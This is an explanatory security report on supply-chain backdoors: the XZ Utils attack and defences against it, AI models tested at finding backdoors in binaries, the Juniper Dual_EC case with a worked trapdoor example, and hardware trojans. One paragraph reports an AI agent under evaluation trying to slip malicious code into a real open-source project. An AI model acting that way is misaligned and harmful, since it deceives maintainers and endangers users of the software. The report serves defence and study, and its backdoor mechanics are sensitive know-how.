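In *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) divide the attack into five stages: building trust, preparation, injecting the backdoor into the repository, deployment through release archives and distributions, and exploitation. They then consider which familiar defences might have stopped it. The table compares the main ones with the facts of the case.

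| Defence | Stage | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a new maintainer's identity | Building trust | Uncertain; a state or a rich criminal group could supply a real person |
| Two-person review | Preparation and injection | Would have covered the test files, but not the script in the archive |
| Signing | Deployment | None; Tan had a valid key |
| Reproducible build from the archive | Deployment | None; every builder would have reproduced the backdoor |
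| Building from the repository | Deployment | Would have left the backdoor inactive |
| Dependency reduction | Exploitation | Would have kept liblzma out of sshd |

Two-factor logins, signed commits and public release logs mostly protect against someone who steals a maintainer's credentials. A log lets maintainers spot releases they didn't make, but Tan was a maintainer and made the backdoored releases.

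In this case, a preference for signed files did harm. GitHub automatically produces an unsigned archive of the repository for each release, but the archives that Tan uploaded by hand came with signatures. Careful packagers who insisted on a signature therefore got the backdoor, although they would have got a clean library from the automatic archive.

Reproducible builds fail for a similar reason if they start from a compromised archive. If ten packagers had compiled version 5.6.1 from Tan's archive under identical conditions, their copies would have matched bit for bit, and all would have contained the backdoor. Lins and colleagues therefore want developers to make the archive reproducible from the repository. They also suggest a public log that records a fingerprint of each released file and the exact version of the source behind it. Anyone could then rebuild the file and compare the fingerprints,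 and Tan's altered script would have caused a mismatch. This check would only work if mismatches were rare, but in 2024 they were normal because many developers generated part of the archive on their own computers.

Building straight from the repository would most clearly have stopped the attack in the form it took. The test files would still have been there, but nothing would have unpacked them. Arch Linux switched XZ Utils to this method on 28 March, but the method was far from standard practice. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on, and found only 10 that used the automatic archive. They couldn't determine the origin of 9 others, and the rest used separately uploaded archives or other channels.

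Attackers who expected packagers to build from the repository would have to put the unpacking script there, where other developers might read it. It might still have gone unnoticed. A two-person rule requires someone else to approve each change, and at XZ Utils that person would have been Collin, who would have seen a damaged compressed file of a kind the project needed.

Several of Tan's other changes did get past a second person. In November 2021 Tan proposed that another project, libarchive, replace a function for printing text with a less secure one, and its developers approved the change. Nobody knows whether this was connected with the later attack. Git lists Collin as the committer of the change that sabotaged Landlock, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the stray full stop. When Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off ifunc, a bot labelled the request ready to merge because Tan was a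 listed contact for XZ Utils and had a history of contributions, and Google soon approved it. A two-person rule also works only if the two people are independent, and this operation seems to have used several accounts.

It would be better to store the commands that generate the test files instead of the finished files, as Lins and colleagues suggest. Tan would then have had to show reviewers a program that produced the hidden code, or explain why there wasn't one.

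Reducing dependencies can protect a program even if nobody recognises the malicious code. Przymus and Durieux report that systemd has been cutting its dependencies and that OpenSSH has looked for ways to make the distributions' modification unnecessary. Autoconf, a tool that generates build scripts, was adding syntax checks that could catch a trick like the one with Landlock. Lins and colleagues also suggest running such libraries in separate processes with few privileges, as Android does with its media decoders. Removing the dependency or isolating the library would have protected sshd, but the backdoored library would still have been on the machine, and the attackers could have looked for another program that loaded it.

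Projects might also be able to watch contributors rather than code. Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, found that Tan changed about 132 lines per file on average and Collin about 47, and that Tan's largest changes came around the time of the attack. But they already knew that Tan was the attacker. Tan did a lot of work on documentation and translations, which can easily produce large changes, and some of Tan's harmless commits came at odd hours too. A study of a single known attacker can't show how many honest contributors such a method would also flag, which one would need to know to judge it.

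### How well do reviewers catch deliberate flaws?

The best-known experiment on this question ended badly. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested Linux kernel developers with what they called hypocrite commits, which It's FOSS describes as changes that look beneficial but introduce critical problems. The official investigation found that the researchers sent the patches under false identities in August 2020 (quoted in Machek 2021, a reply on the kernel mailing list).

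They submitted five patches from two invented accounts, according to an article from the news site LWN quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was an ordinary bug fix sent from the wrong account by mistake. Another was meant to insert a bug, but they got the bug wrong, so the patch was valid. The other three contained real bugs, and the maintainers rejected all three, though not always because of the bug.

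Three rejected patches out of three are very little evidence that reviewers reliably catch deliberate bugs. If reviewers let through a fraction *q* of such patches, the chance that they reject three in a row is (1 − *q*)³, which stays above 5 per cent until *q* reaches about 0.63. The result is therefore compatible with reviewers missing more than half of all deliberate bugs. The patches also came from strangers, whereas Tan had spent two years earning trust.

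Corbet (2021), in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*, reports that before the objections began, the paper's peer-review scores put it in the top 5 per cent of submissions to that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues asked the symposium to reconsider, complaining among other things that no public record showed which commits were malicious, which made them harder to fix. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) announced on 21 April that Linux had banned the university from contributing and that the computer science department had suspended the research. Kernel developers also started removing the university's other patches, but later left most of them in place.

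Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper five days later. They wrote that they had experimented on the kernel community without appropriate consent and approval, and should have worked with it beforehand. IEEE S&P (2021) then published a statement on the paper's technical and ethical problems and on planned changes to how the conference handles research ethics.

One difficulty is that reviewers who know a test is coming will read more carefully than usual. But a project's leaders could agree to a test without telling every reviewer, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails.

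Code review worked in a more recent case. In August 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that an AI agent under evaluation had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A bystander read the proposed change and publicly called it malicious, and the maintainer rejected it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The bystander could see the malicious code in the proposed change, whereas the script that activated the XZ Utils backdoor was never in one.

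### Can AI models find backdoors in ordinary software?

An AI model could read far more code than volunteers have time for, including compiled programs, which few people can read. *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on XZ Utils. The researchers compiled the backdoored version 5.6.0 and a clean version, 5.4.7. A standard tool turned both back into approximate source code and listed 79 functions that differed. A language model summarised each function and rated how sensitive its behaviour was, for instance whether it opened network connections or read passwords. It then judged whether the changes in the five highest-rated functions fitted the library's purpose.

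OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly labelled the update malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini also ranked the backdoor's functions among the top five, but it labelled the update benign when it worked from its own summaries and malicious when it worked from GPT-5's.

This is a good result, but having a clean version to compare against made the task much easier, because it narrowed the search from a whole library to 79 functions. GPT-5 also came out more than a year after the backdoor became famous, so its training data may well have included descriptions of it.

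Udeshi and colleagues also built a larger test of 392 pairs of versions, with three kinds of malware planted in six programs. At its best, GPT-5 mini found 64 per cent of the malicious updates, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. The second figure is so high partly because three-quarters of the updates in the test were malicious. These results imply about 4 false alarms among the 98 clean updates. If one real update in 10,000 were malicious, a tool with the same error rates would raise about 600 false alarms for every correct one.

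Users often have no clean version of a program to compare with. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, 2026) planted backdoors in open-source server programs and gave AI agents only the compiled programs and reverse-engineering tools. In most tasks the agent had to identify the exact function containing the backdoor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 49 per cent of the backdoors, the best result at the time, although a skilled human could have spotted them fairly easily. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28 per cent of the time. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false-positive rate below 0.001 per cent.

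In one task, the researchers added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command in a certain field of an incoming message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but attributed this to dnsmasq's legitimate scripts and moved on without checking where the command came from. Reviewers made the same kind of mistake with Tan's test files, because they had an innocent explanation for files they couldn't read.

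False-alarm rates vary widely around the average. In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, one version of GPT-5.2 found 46 per cent of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. The best score rose from 21 per cent for models released by March 2025 to 49 per cent for those released by February 2026, so newer models can probably do better.

False alarms get less attention than they should. *MalTotal* (2026), which proposes using language models to scan source code in millions of repositories, began with a pilot study that used only malicious samples. Such a study can show whether a model can interpret malicious code, but not how often it would flag harmless code.

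### Infected copies that stayed online

Some copies of the backdoor remained online after Freund discovered it. Developers often distribute software as container images, which bundle a program with the parts of an operating system it needs, and they build new images on top of old ones. Binarly, a security company that sells scanning software, reported in *Persistent Risk* (August 2025) that 12 Debian images with the backdoor were still on Docker Hub, a large public collection of such images. It then searched for images built on those 12 and found another 24. Four of those 24 were the latest version available.

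The full number is probably higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and no index of which images are built on which others, so Binarly checked a hand-compiled list of likely candidates. It considered only Debian images and didn't look for further images built on the 24.

Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the original 12 Docker images, but the maintainers left them up as "historical artifacts", according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. Binarly partly agrees with the maintainers. Users should choose current images anyway, and an attacker would need the matching private key and network access to a container running an SSH server. Whoever planted the backdoor presumably still has the key.

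## Case report: the Dual_EC random-number generator in Juniper firewalls

In 2012, intruders planted a backdoor in Juniper's firewalls by replacing a 32-byte number, and the firewalls ran as before. The XZ Utils backdoor, by comparison, was almost 89,000 bytes of compiled code and slowed down every login. Replacing one number was enough in Juniper's case because of how the firewalls made their encryption keys.

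### Why predictable random numbers break encryption

A company with two offices can put a firewall in each and have the firewalls encrypt all traffic between them, creating a virtual private network (VPN). The firewalls must first agree on a secret key over a connection that an eavesdropper may be recording. They use a method called Diffie–Hellman. Each firewall generates a secret random number, calculates a public value from it, and sends that value to the other. Each then combines its own secret number with the other's public value, and both get the same key. An eavesdropper who sees only the public values can't calculate the key, but one who can also predict either secret number can, however good the encryption is.

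Computers have few sources of real randomness. They collect a little from physical events and stretch it with a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that turns a short secret starting value into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state at one moment can calculate every number that follows.

When two firewalls set up a VPN connection, each sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, so that every session gets different keys. An eavesdropper can read the nonces, so some of the generator's outputs are public. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, therefore say the most important design goal for such a generator is that nobody can predict its outputs from its other outputs. With Dual_EC, anyone who knows one secret number can make that prediction.

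### The secret number behind Dual_EC

Dual_EC does arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, which is the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2. The straight line through two points meets the curve at a third point, and flipping the sign of *y* there gives the sum of the first two. Adding a point to itself uses the tangent at that point instead. Mathematicians write *nP* for the sum of *n* copies of a point *P*. A computer can calculate *nP* quickly even if *n* is enormous, but nobody has published a practical way to find *n* from *P* and *nP* on a large curve. A good deal of cryptography relies on this difficulty.

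The generator has two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. Its state is a number *s*, and *x*(...) means the *x*-coordinate of a point. Starting from a secret *s*₀, it calculates:

- the new state, *s*₁ = *x*(*s*₀*P*)
- the output, *r*₁ = *x*(*s*₁*Q*)
- the next state, *s*₂ = *x*(*s*₁*P*)

It then outputs *x*(*s*₂*Q*), and so on. An outsider who sees *r*₁ can't work back to *s*₁, so the design looks safe. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, showed that somebody might have a shortcut.

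Suppose an attacker knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. The attacker sees *r*₁ and uses the curve's equation to find a point *R* with that *x*-coordinate. *R* is either *s*₁*Q* or its mirror image, which has the opposite *y*. If it is *s*₁*Q*, multiplying by *d* gives

*dR* = *d*(*s*₁*Q*) = *s*₁(*dQ*) = *s*₁*P*

and the *x*-coordinate of *s*₁*P* is *s*₂, the generator's next state. The mirror image leads to the same *x*-coordinate, so the attacker doesn't need to know which point it was. From *s*₂ the attacker can calculate all later output.

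Whoever chooses *Q* can easily arrange to know *d*. They pick a secret number *e*, calculate *d* from it, and publish *Q* = *eP*, which looks like any other point.

A very small curve shows this with real numbers. Take *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 and count only with the whole numbers from 0 to 16, starting again at 0 after 16. Let *P* = (5, 1). Its first nine multiples are:

| *P* | 2*P* | 3*P* | 4*P* | 5*P* | 6*P* | 7*P* | 8*P* | 9*P* |
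|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

The next nine points are mirror images of the first nine in reverse order, so 10*P* has the same *x* as 9*P*, 11*P* the same as 8*P*, and 18*P* the same as *P*. The sequence repeats after 19 steps, so 20*P* is *P*.

The designer secretly picks 7 and publishes *Q* = 7*P* = (0, 6). The matching *d* is 11, because 77 = 4 × 19 + 1 and so 11*Q* = 77*P* = *P*. The generator starts at *s*₀ = 3.

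1. The new state is *x*(3*P*) = 10.
2. The output is *x*(10*Q*) = *x*(70*P*) = *x*(13*P*) = 16.
3. The next state is *x*(10*P*) = 7.

The attacker sees only the 16. Two points on the curve have that *x*-coordinate, (16, 4) and (16, 13). Multiplying them by 11 gives (7, 11) and (7, 6), respectively. Both have *x* = 7, which is the generator's next state, so the attacker can calculate *x*(7*Q*) = 13 before the generator outputs it.

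Anyone could find *d* on this curve by trying all the multiples. The curve in Juniper's firewalls has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points, too many to try.

The real generator also drops two of the 32 bytes of each *x*-coordinate before output. The attacker has to guess them, which leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 candidates, about half of which don't correspond to any point on the curve. ScreenOS took 32 bytes at a time, 30 from one point and 2 from the next, so an attacker could check each guess against the last two bytes. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues report in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that this usually leaves one to three possible states.

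### How the generator became a standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, published the NSA's design as one of four approved generators in June 2006. Even apart from *d*, it was a poor generator because it was very slow and its output was slightly biased, as two groups of cryptographers had shown that spring.

Emails that became public in 2014 show that John Kelsey of NIST had asked where *Q* came from as early as October 2004. He put the question to Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop. Johnson replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key, which is the secret number *e* in the example above. He added that *Q* could also have been generated in a way that left nobody knowing *d*, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it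 publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

Ferguson apparently reported the attack to one of the standards committees in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST then added instructions for doing so but recommended against it. Under its rules, a product that used its own points also could not be certified, so companies selling to the government had a strong reason to keep the NSA's.

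A revision in March 2007 made the generator easier to attack. The standard allowed programs to mix extra input, such as the time, into the state at each call. In the 2006 version this happened before the step from *s*₁ to *s*₂, so an attacker who saw one short output could not calculate the next state. The revised version took one more step with *P* before mixing in the extra input, so the attacker could recover the state and then had only to guess that input. The official reason for the change was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have fully protected earlier outputs.

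None of this directly proves that the NSA kept *d*. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and had been happy for others to choose different constants, which is hard to reconcile with the certification rule. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Together with the emails, this is strong evidence about the standard's *Q*, but much weaker evidence about Juniper's, which was a different point.

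The NSA also seems to have paid for the generator's adoption. In *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) reported from two sources that the security company RSA received $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in BSafe, its toolkit for software developers. The sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company by presenting the generator as an advance in security. In a reply examined on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, RSA categorically denied having a secret contract to include a generator known to be flawed. This mainly denies that RSA knew of the flaw, which is compatible with the employees' account. If the employees were right, RSA's managers used their full authority over the product to serve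 someone else's purpose without realising it.

Tests on BSafe showed how practical the attack could be. Bernstein and other researchers put their own constants into several software libraries and measured how long it took to break a secure web connection. A small cluster of 16 processors needed at most about two and a half seconds for one version of BSafe. It needed 64 minutes for another, because that version revealed fewer bytes of each output.

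### What changed in ScreenOS 6.2

Juniper seemed to have dealt with the problem. ScreenOS used Juniper's own *Q*, and Juniper said ScreenOS also passed Dual_EC's output through an older generator, X9.31, before using it. An attacker needs to see Dual_EC's raw output, so this step should have been enough even if somebody knew *d*.

The ANSI X9.31 generator that was supposed to process Dual_EC's output never ran. Checkoway and colleagues compared ScreenOS 6.1, the last version without Dual_EC, with version 6.2, released in October 2008, and found five changes that mattered.

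| Part of ScreenOS | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of X9.31's starting values | Randomness from the system | Dual_EC with Juniper's own *Q* | Gave anyone who knew *d* a generator to attack |
| Reseeding of X9.31 | After 10,000 calls | On every call | Sent every request through the faulty code |
| Loop counter | Private to one function | Global, shared with the reseeding function | Made the program skip X9.31 |
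| Nonce length | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Exposed nearly a whole point |
| Nonces | Made when needed | Made in advance and queued | Usually put the nonce before the secret number it could reveal |

The loop counter is the least obvious of these. When another part of ScreenOS needed random numbers, the following happened:

1. The main function set the counter to 0 and called the reseeding function.
2. The reseeding function filled a 32-byte area of memory with Dual_EC output. It copied 8 bytes to X9.31 as a seed and 24 as a key, and left the counter at 32.
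3. The main function reached a loop that was supposed to replace those 32 bytes with X9.31 output, 8 bytes at a time, for as long as the counter was below 32.
4. The counter was already 32, so the loop did nothing. The caller received the 32 bytes of Dual_EC output that were still in memory.

Someone who reads only the main function will conclude that it returns X9.31 output. Several experienced researchers knew that the function probably contained a bug, but they missed this one when they read it. Willem Pinckaers, an independent researcher, later noticed the shared counter.

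The longer nonces sent the generator's output over the internet. A 20-byte nonce would have left an attacker 12 bytes of the *x*-coordinate to guess, or 2⁹⁶ possibilities, which is far too many to search. A 32-byte nonce contained all 30 bytes that the generator reveals of one point, plus two more that help to check a guess.

An attacker who recovers the generator's state can compute later numbers but not earlier ones, so a connection's nonce can reveal its Diffie–Hellman secret only if the nonce was generated first. ScreenOS generated them in that order because it drew both from queues filled in advance, even though it prepared the Diffie–Hellman value before the nonce when it wrote a message. On a simple setup, ScreenOS filled the nonce queue at startup with the first four numbers it generated, and the queue of secret numbers with the fifth and sixth. The first connection used number 1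 as its nonce and number 5 as its secret, so anyone who knew *d* could compute the secret from the nonce. Without the queues, an attacker would have had to record earlier connections too.

To test this, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper SSG 550M firewall. They chose a *Q* for which they knew *d*, put it into the firmware, and corrected a self-test and a checksum to match. They then set up three VPN configurations, made a connection to each, and recorded the traffic. They decrypted each connection using only its own packets.

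The attack fails against one mode of the older key-exchange protocol, IKEv1, because the two sides encrypt their nonces. In another mode, the two sides share a password, which the attacker has to know or guess. The researchers used a password they knew. The newer protocol, IKEv2, is easier to attack because a shared password doesn't affect its keys.

The attack needed each of the first four 2008 changes, and all five arrived in one release. That could mean somebody designed them to work together, but they also belonged to one redesign of closely related code, so their arriving together is weaker evidence of intent than five unrelated changes would be. Some have possible innocent explanations. In the researchers' measurements, Dual_EC took about 125 times as long as X9.31, which is a good reason to prepare numbers in advance. The 32-byte nonce is harder to justify, since most devices send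 20 bytes and the researchers know of no cryptographic benefit from more. They found no reason for the global counter and called the flaw perplexing. In their draft, they attribute the changes to a mixture of deliberate design decisions, accidents and oversights. Telling these apart would require Juniper's internal records.

### The intruders' constant and the master password

According to Bloomberg, the 2012 intruders first stole a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. Juniper noticed the theft but didn't notice that the intruders came back a short time later to alter the code.

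The intruders who changed *Q* also had to change the stored answer for Dual_EC's self-test, in which the firewall runs the generator from a fixed starting value and compares the result with that answer. The new *Q* gives a different result, so the test would have failed if they had left the old answer in place. Because they changed both, the test passed and confirmed that the generator was working correctly with the intruders' *Q*.

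ScreenOS later acquired a second backdoor, a master password that gave administrator access to anyone who used it to log in over SSH or Telnet, an older protocol. Bloomberg reports that it was disguised as debugging code. With the first backdoor, an eavesdropper who knew the new *d* could read VPN traffic without contacting the firewall, and left no trace. Logging in with the password left a small record, although Juniper warned that a skilled intruder could delete it.

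Sources disagree about when the password appeared. Bloomberg, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, dates it to 2014, as does CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. Checkoway and colleagues date it to before the release of version 6.3.0r17 in April 2013. Worrall (2020), a repost of Juniper's original notice to customers, also gives 6.3.0r17 as the first affected version. The earlier date seems more reliable, because anyone with a copy of that release can look for the password in it. Checkoway and colleagues warn that their sources for release dates never agree exactly, but they say nothing to suggest an error of a year.

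In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper published an article assuring customers that ScreenOS was not vulnerable to the Dual_EC problem. Juniper cited two safeguards, its own *Q* and the second generator, X9.31, but apparently checked neither against the product it was selling. By then the firewalls had been shipping with the intruders' *Q* for about a year, and X9.31 had been idle for five years.

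### Disclosure and the first repair

Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. CISA's *Juniper Releases Out-of-band Security Advisory for ScreenOS* (2015), a US government alert issued the same day, recommended updating all affected versions. Juniper has never explained what prompted the review or how the reviewers spotted the code.

Juniper also didn't say what the code was, so outsiders compared the old and new releases. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a blog post from two days later, records researchers working this out on Twitter. They found the password soon after, and the revision history of Juniper Networks' security bulletin (2015) notes that a researcher made it public on 20 December. From then on, anyone could use it against a firewall whose owner hadn't installed the update. The intruders' *d* stayed secret because nobody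 can calculate it from the new *Q*, which was in every release.

An update couldn't protect traffic that someone had already recorded. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, warned that an attacker could decrypt it and told users to change any passwords they had sent through an affected VPN.

The repair changed surprisingly little. Juniper restored its own *Q* and left the rest alone, including the loop that never ran, as the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out within days on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. Juniper and the US government advised customers to install the update, which shut out the intruders. If anybody knew the *d* for Juniper's original *Q*, the update also restored that party's access. Juniper promised to remove Dual_EC from ScreenOS altogether only in January 2016, after press coverage of the outside research.

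### Why tests of the output could not reveal the change

A buyer worried about a random-number generator might collect a large sample of its output and look for patterns. In 2008, tests of this kind revealed a faulty generator in the Linux distribution Debian.

Statistical tests of the output couldn't have exposed the intruders' *Q*. The old and new constants were both ordinary points on the same curve, and as far as anyone knows, only someone with *d* can tell their outputs apart. Dual_EC does have a slight bias, which shows up in the number of curve points that fit each 30-byte block of output. The researchers' draft gives an average of 65,536.78 for Dual_EC and 65,536.02 for truly random blocks, with a spread of about 256 in both cases. Detecting such a small difference would take tens or hundreds of thousands of connections, and it would only show that the device was using Dual_EC, because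 the count doesn't involve *Q*.

The same draft describes a much more visible flaw. Because of a programming mistake, neither the first nor the thirty-first byte of a ScreenOS nonce was ever zero. In random data, each would be zero once in 256 times on average. The chance that 500 random nonces contain no zero in either position is (255/256)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. A tester who checked those two bytes could therefore have discovered soon after 2008 that the nonces weren't coming from a sound X9.31 generator, but nobody is known to have checked. The flaw was the same before and after the intruders' change, so finding it in 2012 would not have revealed the intrusion.

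Comparing each release with the previous one would have shown the new constant immediately. Outsiders found it that way in 2015, but they already knew something was wrong. A reviewer in 2012 would have seen a new number and a matching change to the expected test result, just as with a legitimate change of constant. Rebuilding the software from source might not have helped either, since Juniper Networks told Wyden that the attacker had been able to change the source code.

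### Why certification missed the unused generator

The US government requires much of the cryptographic equipment it buys to meet a standard called FIPS 140, and accredited laboratories check products against it. ScreenOS had a certificate for X9.31, but the laboratory didn't notice that X9.31 never ran.

Such tests probably missed the fault mainly because they check whether an algorithm gives the right answers to fixed inputs. Juniper's X9.31 code would have passed because the code itself was correct. The fault was in the function that should have called it. Checkoway and colleagues suggest tracing every random number back to the routine that produced it, or recording which parts of a program run. Either check could have shown that the X9.31 generator was not running. They also note that the federal guidelines partly require the kind of shared variables that made the fault hard to see.

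Bernstein and colleagues describe another failure, in a certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its Dual_EC generator failed its self-test every time. Anyone who tried to use it would have noticed at once, so it seems that neither the testing laboratory nor any customer had tried.

Juniper never sought certification for Dual_EC itself, and under NIST's rules it couldn't have obtained it with its own *Q*. Meeting the federal standard is therefore an unlikely motive for adding such a slow and suspect generator.

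### Who was responsible

The former official and the Juniper employees who spoke to Bloomberg gave the most specific explanation for the 2008 decision. They said that Pentagon officials visited Juniper at least once a year to go over planned upgrades, and that the Department of Defense made Dual_EC a condition for certain future contracts. Some engineers knew about the 2007 warning and were concerned, but NIST had approved the generator and the Department was a large customer.

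Earlier evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. Reuters' *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020) describes a 2016 message in which Juniper told a security researcher that it had added Dual_EC because of a "customer requirement". Juniper later told Congress much the same. The Department of Defense has declined to discuss the matter. So it is well established that a customer asked for Dual_EC, but only anonymous, apparently well-placed sources identify that customer.

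Nobody has established where Juniper's *Q* came from, which is the most important gap in the case. If the customer supplied the point, the NSA may have been able to read the traffic of every firewall that used it. Juniper could have ruled this out in 2008 by deriving *Q* from a published phrase with a standard scrambling function, as Green suggested. Anyone could then have checked that nobody had chosen *Q* for its *d*. Juniper has offered no evidence that it did this.

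Members of Congress asked the NSA whether it had requested points different from the published ones, according to questions released by the office of Rep. Stephen Lynch. Juniper may no longer be able to answer that question. Reuters reports that the company told Congress in 2020 that it had never investigated why it installed Dual_EC, and SecurityWeek reports that nobody involved in the decision still works there. The NSA's missing "lessons learned" report might help, but only Wyden's staff have described it, so the evidence for any particular account of its contents is weak.

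There is more evidence about who the 2012 intruders were. Juniper blames a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit. Two people told Reuters that investigators had concluded it was the Chinese government, and Bloomberg, citing two sources and an internal document, identified the hacking group APT 5. China denies responsibility. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in the Schneier on Security post *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* that the Reuters report contained many unsubstantiated claims. The document Bloomberg reported on a year later partly addresses that complaint. But all these accounts seem to go back to one investigation, which Juniper commissioned and has never published, so they don't independently confirm one another. The public evidence makes China the likely culprit, but outsiders can't check the investigators' reasoning.

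It is also unclear what the intruders gained. FCW's *Lawmakers press NSA for answers about Juniper hack from 2015* (2021) quotes a letter in which members of Congress say that an adversary likely could decrypt the communications of many businesses and government agencies for about three years. This does not show that the adversary actually decrypted them. No victim other than Juniper has come forward, but passive decryption leaves no trace for a victim to find.

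### How one party's access became another's

Some officials want encrypted products to include a way in that only the authorities can use. The NSA's term for this is NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". In theory, Dual_EC fits this description well, because even people who know exactly how it works can't use it without *d*, just as knowing how the XZ Utils backdoor worked didn't help anyone who lacked its private key.

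As far as anyone knows, the intruders never learned the *d* for Juniper's *Q*. They didn't need it, because keeping that *d* secret didn't prevent them from replacing *Q* with a point for which they had their own *d*.

In its letter to Wyden, Juniper stated that Dual_EC neither caused nor aided the intrusion. Green told CyberScoop that this statement was technically true, since the hackers didn't use Dual_EC to break in, but that the statement obscured what they did once inside.

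A better argument on Juniper's side is that intruders who could edit the source code could have weakened any generator, so Dual_EC may have made little difference. The master password gives this some support, because it was a cruder addition to the code than a changed constant and still went unnoticed for more than two and a half years. Juniper's reviewers might also have missed a larger change to the random-number generator. But the intruders would then have needed their own way to keep others from exploiting the weakness, which the 2008 code already provided to whoever controlled *Q*.

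Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA now has to weigh the possible damage before it seeks a backdoor, and arrange for some kind of warning in case an adversary finds and manipulates it. With Dual_EC, anyone using the original *d* to read traffic would have been warned automatically, because it would have stopped working on each firewall that installed the new releases from August 2012. No public warning followed for more than three years. Perhaps nobody had that *d*, or nobody was using it on updated firewalls. Somebody may also have noticed and kept quiet, since warning Juniper's customers would have meant explaining how they knew.

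## Experiments with hardware trojans: how chips are altered and how alterations are found

Juniper's customers could shut out the intruders by installing an update, and outside researchers found the altered constant by comparing two releases. But nobody can patch a chip's circuits after manufacture, and examining them in detail usually means destroying the chip. Researchers have therefore learned most of what they know about hardware trojans by designing their own and trying existing tests on them.

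### From design file to finished chip

A chip consists mainly of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A few transistors make a logic gate, which combines ones and zeros in a fixed way. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Other small groups, called flip-flops, each store a one or a zero.

Engineers describe what the chip should do in a language much like program code, rather than drawing these parts one by one, and they buy ready-made blocks for common jobs. Design software turns the description into gates from a library of a few hundred standard cells, then arranges the cells in rows and connects them with wires. This produces a layout file that specifies the shapes on every layer of the chip. Most design companies send this file to a foundry, and other companies may package, test and distribute the finished chips.

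| Stage | Who could alter the chip | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased design blocks | The block's supplier | Include extra logic in the block |
| Design | An engineer at the design company | Add lines to the design code |
| Design software | The software's maker, or someone who tampers with it | Add circuits during translation into gates |
| Placement and wiring | The design company or a contractor | Change gates and wires while the signals still have readable names |
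| Foundry | An employee with access to the files, or someone who intercepts them | Swap cells, fill unused space or change the silicon itself |
| Packaging, testing, distribution and assembly | A contractor or distributor | Replace genuine chips with altered ones |

Most of these people are insiders, because they have legitimate authority over some part of the product, but their opportunities differ. Someone who writes design code can add a large circuit and let software fit it into the layout. Someone at the foundry gets a crowded layout with every cell already placed, and has to work out what the wires do.

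### A processor with a hidden mode

In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues showed what an attacker could do at the design stage by making two malicious versions of the Leon3, an open-source processor of about 1.79 million gates.

A processor normally stops ordinary programs from reading or changing the operating system's memory. In one version, an added circuit turned off this protection when a particular sequence of bytes appeared in the data passing through the processor. An ordinary program could then find its own entry in the operating system's records and give itself administrator rights. The circuit added 959 gates to the processor, an increase of 0.05 per cent.

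The other version took 1,341 extra gates, or 0.08 per cent, and could run a hidden program. The processor kept this program in a reserved part of its cache, a small and fast memory on the chip, so other software couldn't see it. The researchers used it to build a login backdoor:

1. The attacker sends the computer a network packet it didn't ask for.
2. The operating system reads the packet to check it for damage and then discards it. By reading the packet, it has already passed the attacker's data through the processor, which recognises the trigger and loads the hidden program.
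3. The hidden program waits for a login with the password "letmein" and makes the password check succeed.
4. It then removes itself and gives back the reserved part of the cache.

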